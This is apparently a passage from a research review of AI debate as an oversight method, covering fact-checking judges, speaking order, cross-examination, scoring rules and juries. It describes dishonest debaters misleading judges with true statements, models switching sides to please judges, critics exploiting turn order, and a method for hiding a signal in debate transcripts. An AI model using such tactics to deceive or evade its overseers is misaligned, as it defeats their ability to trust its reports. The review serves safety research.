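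The hardest case is knowledge that a model absorbed in training and can't trace to any source. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no particular tool that can verify it. Such knowledge could make up most of a stronger system's advantage over its judge, as it does for an experienced doctor, and a rule that admitted only checkable evidence would exclude it.

### When a few fact checks make the judge worse

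Another option is to let the judge check a few statements. A small experiment with Llama models tested this using page-length descriptions of three fictional continents, written by Claude Opus 4.6. Each of the 106 questions had a right answer and a plausible wrong one. One question was whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened an alliance's economic position relative to its rival.

Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B read the relevant description and debated each question three times, with each side making three statements per debate. The judge was either the same 70B model or the smaller Llama 3 8B. The judge couldn't read the description, but it could ask a fact checker whether the description supported particular statements from the debate. The fact checker was another copy of the 70B model, which had the description and could answer "yes", "no" or "not addressed".

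| Checks allowed | Dishonest side's wins, 70B judge | Dishonest side's wins, 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |

With two checks, the 70B judge ruled for the dishonest side in about 30 of 318 debates, compared with six of 318 without checks. The 8B judge, also tested on 318 debates per setting, did worse with checks too, although its increases in errors with one and five checks could be due to chance. The 70B judge made no mistakes in 39 debates with 20 checks each, but it would have had almost an even chance of doing the same at its error rate without checks.

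The experimenter read the debates that a judge had decided correctly without fact checks but incorrectly with them, and found two main causes. The first was that the fact checker wrongly rejected true or roughly true statements by the honest side when the judge checked them. For example, a judge asked whether, according to the text, one party had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text included the payment but not whether anyone had disputed it, so the correct answer was "not addressed". The fact checker answered "no", which made the honest side look wrong.

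In the second, the judge checked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest side. The fact checker confirmed it, and the judge concluded that the dishonest side had the better case.

The first cause accounted for about 60% of the 70B judge's new errors, and the second for about 80% of the 8B judge's. A better fact checker would therefore probably help the larger judge more. Even a perfect one wouldn't stop the smaller judge from choosing poor questions and drawing the wrong conclusions from correct answers, as it did here.

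A confirmed statement is weak evidence that a debater is honest, because dishonest debaters also say many true things. Suppose 95% of the honest side's statements are true and 80% of the dishonest side's are. If the judge checks one random statement by a debater and finds it true, the chance that the debater is honest rises only from 50% to 54%. If the statement is false, the chance that the debater is dishonest rises to 80%. But if the fact checker also rejects one true statement in ten, that chance is only 66% after a rejection. A judge with few checks should use them on statements that would settle the question, and shouldn't reward a debater just for passing a check.

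Other model judges make similar mistakes outside debate. *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) tested four judges on the values that AI agents enter when they use software tools. All four judges' scores for 59 wrong values rose when excerpts containing the same values were added. With the excerpts, three judges accepted between 28 and 49 of the wrong values, while the fourth, Qwen3.8-27B, accepted two. Elasky and colleagues found that judges who accepted wrong solutions to visual puzzles had nearly always checked the proposer's own examples without testing its rule on the new grid.

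The Llama result may not hold for stronger debaters. The 70B judge was right 98% of the time even with no evidence it could trust, which suggests that the dishonest side argued badly. In the published example, the dishonest side helped its opponent by conceding that the alliance's iron output had eventually exceeded its earlier bronze output. A debater willing to invent a convincing history would probably have won more often against a judge with no checks, so adding checks might have helped.

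### Misleading with true statements

Requiring every statement to be true would rule out invented evidence. Costello and colleagues found that instructing GPT-4o to be accurate cut its power to promote conspiracy theories by about two-thirds and reduced the share of clearly false claims from 22.8% to 5.9%. But false claims may not explain most of the persuasion. Without the instruction, the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims still raised belief by 11.5 points, almost the same as the overall average of 11.9.

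A model can also slant its account without leaving anything out. In *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026), 12 model configurations summarised six facts for a decision-maker, three in favour of an option and three against. When a model had a goal, such as encouraging people to invest, it included almost the same facts as when it was neutral. But it tended to put the favourable ones earlier and describe them more warmly, or soften the others, for instance by changing a maximum cost of $8,900 to "just $8,900". Rules against false statements and omissions would allow all of this. *JANUS* measured the summaries and not their effect on readers, so it doesn't show how far such slanting changes decisions.

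Hu, He and colleagues (2026) found in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* that AI readers often accepted unsupported claims based on fragments that were each true, even after a judge reviewed the same evidence. Checking whether the evidence supported the claim improved the readers' decisions.

Debate can counter this kind of deception when it affects the verdict, because the opponent can supply the missing facts or dispute the inference. The opponent has no incentive to do so when the verdict is already right. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The bridge is unsafe, and a debater proves it with accurate evidence, but selects evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance caused the damage. The judge reaches the right verdict but may also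 blame the maintenance crew, even though nobody debated who was at fault.

Holland and colleagues prove a mathematical version of this for the 2023 debate method by Brown-Cohen and colleagues. In that method, a debater estimates a probability at each step, and the rules have to tolerate small errors in these estimates. A debater can use this tolerance to signal the answer to a second, hidden question by shifting every estimate by a small amount Δ, up if the answer is yes and down if it is no.

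The main result has two parts. Let d be 150 × K, where K is that method's measure of how fragile the result is. If Δ is below 1/(16d), the debater's chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of what the correct computation would give. Meanwhile, the information in the transcript about the hidden question grows at least in proportion to

Δ² × T,

where T is the number of steps, until the transcript has revealed a substantial share of the answer. A biased coin shows why. A single flip reveals almost nothing about whether a coin lands heads 51% or 49% of the time, but 10,000 flips reveal which it is with about 98% reliability.

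The leak is slow in this setting. Even with K = 1, Δ must be below 1/2,400, and the debater would need about 5.8 million steps to send a signal as clear as the 10,000 coin flips. So the theorem proves that correct verdicts and accurate statements don't rule out a hidden message, but not that a short debate could carry much of one. The bridge example suggests that ordinary language gives a debater far more freedom than small shifts in probability do, but the theorem doesn't cover ordinary language. Holland and colleagues measure how much information the transcript contains, whether or not a reader would notice it or draw a false conclusion.

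A partial remedy is to let the opponent challenge a steady bias across several recent steps as well as an error in one. Averaging over 100 steps can reveal a bias about a tenth as large as the smallest one that checking a single step can reveal. The judge has to do more checking, and the remedy applies only to steady bias, so it would not stop the debater in the bridge example from choosing its evidence selectively.

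### Who would enforce a truthfulness rule

The accuracy instruction weakened persuasion because GPT-4o largely followed it. A system trying to deceive its overseers would have no reason to follow it. Debate is meant to work for such systems too, so something other than the debater must enforce any truthfulness rule for them.

The judge often can't tell which statements are true. Even when the opponent points out a lie, the judge must decide which debater to believe. A developer could penalise false statements in training, but only those that a person or system can identify.

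Michael and colleagues didn't tell their human judges to give lies the maximum penalty, because honest debaters can make mistakes too. Judges still usually ruled strongly against anyone they caught in an obvious lie. This sometimes hurt the honest side. In some debates, the dishonest side convinced the judge that the honest side had lied, and in others the honest side had misread the story. At least one debater on the honest side lied on purpose, thinking it would help. Exposed falsehoods from the honest side contributed to 8% of the wrong verdicts in these debates.

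Rules about evidence are much easier to enforce when a program can check compliance. The program can reject an invented quotation, or run an input to confirm that it causes a failure, without knowing the debater's motives or the answer to the debate. Judging whether genuine quotations represent a story fairly requires understanding the story, and for that the judge still depends on an opponent who has read it.

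## Rules about turns, sides and panels of judges

A debater who uses only genuine quotations can still mislead a judge by speaking last, changing what its terms mean, or exploiting mistakes the judge tends to make. Some debate rules are meant to remove these advantages by controlling when each side speaks, who may ask questions, which answer each side defends and how many judges decide.

### The last word and the first

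In the original game that Irving and colleagues proposed, the debaters take turns. Over three rounds, the second speaker can answer all of the first speaker's statements, but the first speaker can't answer the second's last one. In one of the 2026 training runs, a critic exploited this by agreeing with a solution and then attacking it in its final turn.

Carro and colleagues measured this advantage in their 2025 study of moral dilemmas and contested questions. Four models debated one another in turns, and a fifth, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged. Each of the six pairs held 290 debates, so a judge who ignored speaking order would have favoured the second speaker in about 145. In five of the pairs, the second speaker won far more often than chance would explain.

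The sides they defended may partly explain this. One model chose its side after reading a description of a judge who disagreed with it, and its opponent got the other side. But the real judge didn't hold those views and was told to be objective. If the model that chose also spoke first, as seems likely, it would often have argued against its own beliefs to please the judge in the description. The second speaker would then have defended the side that the models, and probably the real judge, already favoured.

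People may lean the other way, toward the first speaker. In Liu and colleagues' detective-story debates, participants were right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, so the first speaker won about six times in ten whether or not it was honest. However, there were only four stories, and the speaking order never changed within a story. The culprit may have been easier to identify in the two stories where the honest side went first.

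Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026), in *When Order Matters*, also found a first-speaker advantage among models answering as a group. They grouped one strong model with two copies of a weaker one and took a majority vote after four rounds. When the strong model spoke after the weaker ones rather than before, it had less influence and the group was right less often. The study had no judge, so it is weak evidence about verdicts, but it shows that speaking order can change what later speakers write, not only how a reader weighs it.

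Simultaneous statements give both debaters the same chance to reply. In the debates run by Khan and colleagues, each side wrote its statement without seeing the other's for that round, so each could answer two of the other's three statements. The transcript still has to list one side first, so researchers show the judge both orders. Suppose the arguments alone give the honest side a 60% chance of winning, and being listed second adds 15 points while being listed first subtracts 15. The honest side then wins 75% of the time in one order and 45% in the other, which averages to 60%. Swapping the order doesn't work when debaters take turns, because replies would appear before the statements they answer.

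Under these rules, each side still makes one final statement that nobody answers, and could use it to introduce a new falsehood. Liu and colleagues told their debaters not to introduce new evidence in the final round, which would help if someone enforced it. In proposer-critic debates, the two sides can't start at the same time, because the critic needs a solution to criticize.

### Questions that pin a debater down

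Questions are meant to stop a debater from avoiding awkward subjects. Letting human judges ask questions didn't help them in Khan and colleagues' debates, perhaps because a judge who can't see the flaw in an argument doesn't know what to ask, though the opponent often does.

Cross-examination, which Barnes and Christiano introduced to deal with ambiguity, lets the opponent ask the questions. Suppose Alice says there are five primes up to 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). She says three are between 0 and 5, and two are between 5 and 10. If Bob attacks the first count, she lists 2, 3 and 5, and if he attacks the second, she lists 5 and 7. She can defend each count because she changes what "between" means.

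Under their rule, the system saves a copy of Alice each time she makes a statement. Before Bob attacks, he asks these copies whether each range includes 5. The copies haven't seen the later debate, so they don't know which count he will challenge.

- If they include 5 in only one range, the other count is wrong and Bob attacks it.
- If they include it in both, Bob attacks the addition, because Alice has counted 5 twice.
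- If they contradict each other, Bob shows the judge their answers.

The judge sees only the answers that a debater quotes, so the questioning takes little of the judge's attention. In such a short debate, Bob could have just asked Alice what she meant. Cross-examination matters more when the judge would not have time to read definitions of the terms. In the physics debates, "the iceberg's displacement" could refer to the ice alone or to the ice and the air trapped inside it, and the answer could depend on which is meant.

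In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a larger class that includes problems whose proofs may be exponentially long. The judge can't read a proof that long, but Bob can ask separate copies of Alice about the same step, much as police interview suspects in separate rooms. Like the original proof, this result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

There is little practical evidence on this rule. Nobody can copy a person, so human debaters approximated it by returning to an earlier round when someone had changed an answer to suit later events, which relied on good faith. UK AISI notes that more recent experiments with people, such as Michael and colleagues', didn't use cross-examination, and it lists replicating the benefit as an open problem. The rule should be much easier to apply with AI debaters, because a program can show a model only the early part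 of a transcript.

The rule could also hurt an honest debater, because two honest copies may answer an obscure question differently and the dishonest side could present this as a contradiction. Cross-examination also doesn't solve the problem of obfuscated arguments, since a copy of Alice doesn't know where the error is either.

Barnes and Christiano added a rule for claims that are each true but misleading together. In their format, the debate continues with one disputed claim, and the honest side would lose if it had to dispute a true one. Each round therefore also includes the question of which answer is better, given everything both sides have said. The honest side can continue with that question and explain why the claims are misleading. This would help against selective quotation, but the judge then has to decide a broader question than whether one claim is true.

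### Making overconfidence and bad objections costly

Debaters can also gain by overstating their confidence. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. The honest side says 98% and the dishonest side says 99.99%. If the winner is whoever gave the actual outcome the higher probability, the dishonest side wins 98% of the time.

Barnes and Christiano's remedy is a scoring rule that rewards accurate probabilities. With a logarithmic score, each debater receives the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. If the claim is true, the dishonest side leads by only ln(0.9999/0.98), or about 0.02. If the claim is false, the honest side leads by ln(0.02/0.0001), or about 5.3. The honest side's average lead is therefore

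0.02 × 5.3 − 0.98 × 0.02 ≈ 0.09.

Overconfidence no longer pays, provided the judge eventually gets the claim right.

A similar penalty could discourage spurious objections. A critic who earns a reward only when the judge rejects a solution has nothing to lose by objecting. Suppose it instead gains 1 when the judge accepts an objection and loses k when the judge finds it spurious. If q is the chance that the judge accepts it, objecting pays only when

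q > k/(1 + k).

With a penalty of k = 1, the critic gains by objecting only if the judge is more likely than not to accept the objection. If the judge accepts 90% of sound objections and 40% of spurious ones, this penalty deters only the spurious ones. But if the judge accepts 90% of both, no value of k can deter the spurious ones without also deterring the sound ones. The penalty therefore works only as well as the judge can tell sound objections from spurious ones, unless a program can check the objection, for example by running the input that the critic says will fail.

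In Barnes and Christiano's related idea of recursion payments, a debater gives up a small part of its score to choose where the debate goes next, and the debate ends if neither side will do so. This is meant to stop a dishonest debater from returning to the same question indefinitely. The payment is the same for good and bad objections, so setting it too high would also discourage good ones. Kenton and colleagues instead restrained their critic with word limits, which kept training stable but didn't make the critic honest.

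### Assigned sides and chosen sides

Most debate experiments assign one debater a false answer. This setup is useful for testing a judge, but using it in training would produce models skilled at defending false answers. If one model plays both sides of 1,000 questions, it argues for a false answer 1,000 times. Each time the false answer wins, training reinforces whatever misled the judge.

In the original game, debaters choose their own answers. A debater who expects to win more often with the truth will choose it, and so get less practice defending falsehoods. But debaters have this incentive only where the truth already has an advantage. Suppose the judge holds a common misconception, and the true answer would win only 40% of the time against it. Both debaters would then choose the misconception, and the judge would never hear the case for the truth. If sides were assigned, the judge would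 hear that case and accept it 40% of the time.

When Kenton and colleagues let models choose which side to argue in 2024, the models usually chose the correct one, but they had not been trained to win. In a 2025 study by Carro and colleagues, models often switched to the side they expected the judge to favour, which suggests what might happen when a debater knows its judge. In one example, a model that valued duty over retribution faced a judge described as vindictive and inclined towards vigilante justice. Having an opponent didn't reliably prevent switching. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often in consultancy, where there is no opponent, but the two OpenAI models switched more often in debate.

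Hiding the judge's identity might help at first, since models rarely switched without a description of the judge. But a model in training could still learn the judge's preferences from the verdicts.

In consultancy, the models won more often when they argued for what they believed, whether they had chosen that side or the researchers had assigned it.

The arguments debaters made against their own beliefs, which another model had rated as better, also contained more evidence and more attacks on the opponent. Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes more effort and so produces more elaborate arguments, as it can in people, though they doubt that the comparison fully applies to AI.

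If the debate judge shared the debaters' beliefs, it could have sided with them despite the weaker arguments. The finding about argument quality is somewhat reassuring for experiments with assigned sides, because it suggests that models try even when they argue for something they don't believe.

### Cooperation instead of a contest

Another option is to stop rewarding persuasion and ask the models to work out the answer together. Jiang and colleagues propose a method in which two models start with different answers. In each round, they read each other's arguments and look for the crux, the premise or step on which the disagreement depends. Each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or after five rounds. The judge then reads the exchange and decides.

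Whether cooperation was better than debate depended on the judge. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the experts, the weakest judges were 6.3 points more accurate on average after cooperation than after debate. Stronger judges were 3.7 and 2.8 points less accurate. Jiang and colleagues think that stronger judges can learn from the conflict in a debate, while weaker ones find an agreed answer easier to assess.

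But the judges hardly assessed the agreed answer. The models agreed in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini accepted their answer in 605 of 607. Cooperation helped weak judges mainly by leaving them little to decide, so accuracy depended on whether the models had agreed on the right answer, and roughly a third of the time they agreed on the wrong one.

GPT-4o gave in especially often, changing its answer in 86% of its recorded decisions. In 36% of them, it moved from the right answer to the wrong one. On the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, judges were right about 38% of the time after GPT-4o and Claude had cooperated, whereas Claude's original answers were right 64% of the time.

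The models' confidence didn't show which of them to follow. Jiang and colleagues counted "high" confidence as 75% and scored each model by the squared difference between its confidence and the outcome. A model that always gave "high" would score 0.06 when it settled on the right answer and 0.56 when it settled on the wrong one. GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2, the other pair of experts, scored 0.07 to 0.09 when right and 0.50 to 0.55 when wrong, so they must have given "high" most of the time in both cases.

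If one of the two answers is true, at least one side in a debate always defends it. When the models cooperate instead, a dishonest model only has to persuade its partner, and the judge will probably accept what they agree on.

### What a jury can correct

Adding judges is meant to stop a debater from winning through one judge's particular mistakes. It makes a mistake less harmful if only a minority of people share it, but more harmful if most people do. Suppose three in ten people believe that 57 is prime, and a liar's case depends on it. The liar fools a single randomly chosen judge 30% of the time, a majority of three judges 22% of the time, and a majority of seven 13% of the time. If seven in ten people believe it, the figures are 70%, 78% and 87%.

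This is why Voudouris, Witte and Akata recommend diverse juries as a defence against judge hacking. Carro and colleagues tested juries in their 2026 experiments. Among human judges, weighted voting worked best. Each judge's vote counts in proportion to their confidence, so one judge who is 90% confident outvotes two who are each 40% confident. Groups using this method were right 45.8% of the time before the debate and 65.3% after it, compared with 43.1% and 62.5% with ordinary voting.

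Most of that improvement came from the debate rather than from pooling votes. Individual judges in the same data were right 61.3% of the time after a debate, so weighted voting added about 4 points and ordinary voting about 1. If there were 72 groups, as the percentages imply, weighted voting beat ordinary voting by only two verdicts. Discussion did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before people talked and 62.2% afterwards.

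Voting did not clearly make the model juries more accurate. Carro and colleagues told some judges to hold a true general belief about the topic and others to hold a false one, and each group was in the majority equally often. Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 were right 55.3% of the time with weighted voting, up from 52.5% before the debate, but the difference could be due to chance. Seven judges were not significantly more accurate than three. When three judges had to reach a consensus, discussion reduced their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

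### Whether wrong judges were more persuasive

During discussion, judges in the minority on juries of copies of one model gave up a right answer more often than a wrong one, which seems to count against debate. On juries that mixed several models, minority judges gave up a wrong answer more often than a right one.

| Jury | Minority judges who gave up the right answer | Minority judges who gave up the wrong answer |
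|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three judges, mixed models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven judges, mixed models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

The difference between uniform and mixed juries is clear with seven judges, but with three it could be due to chance.

Carro and colleagues suggest that the result for uniform juries may cast doubt on the central claim of debate, that lies are easier to refute than to tell. This seems too strong, because the debate had ended when the judges discussed which side was right. Nobody had assigned them to attack the other answer or rewarded them for finding its flaws, so their discussion didn't test how well a motivated opponent can refute a falsehood.

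Pressure to conform explains much of what happened. In juries of three copies of the same model, 25.1% of minority judges changed their answer during discussion, compared with 8.2% of majority judges. When the jury had to agree, 53.8% of minority judges and 5.1% of majority judges changed theirs. Conformity alone doesn't explain why judges with the right answer changed it more often, but Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the judges told to hold false beliefs may have held them more firmly. The reversal in mixed juries is also evidence against falsehood having a general advantage.

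The results are more useful for designing juries. They suggest that judges should vote separately without having to agree, and that any discussion should involve different models. Discussion raised the accuracy of mixed juries of seven from 58.3% to 64.3%. But Carro and colleagues also gave the judges in mixed juries different demographic personas, so the benefit may not come from the models alone. They didn't test voting without discussion in mixed juries.

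None of the debaters had been trained against these juries. A debater trained that way would learn to exploit errors that most of the judges shared. In Zhou's training runs, which had no opponent, a model trained against three different judges at once became better at fooling all three.
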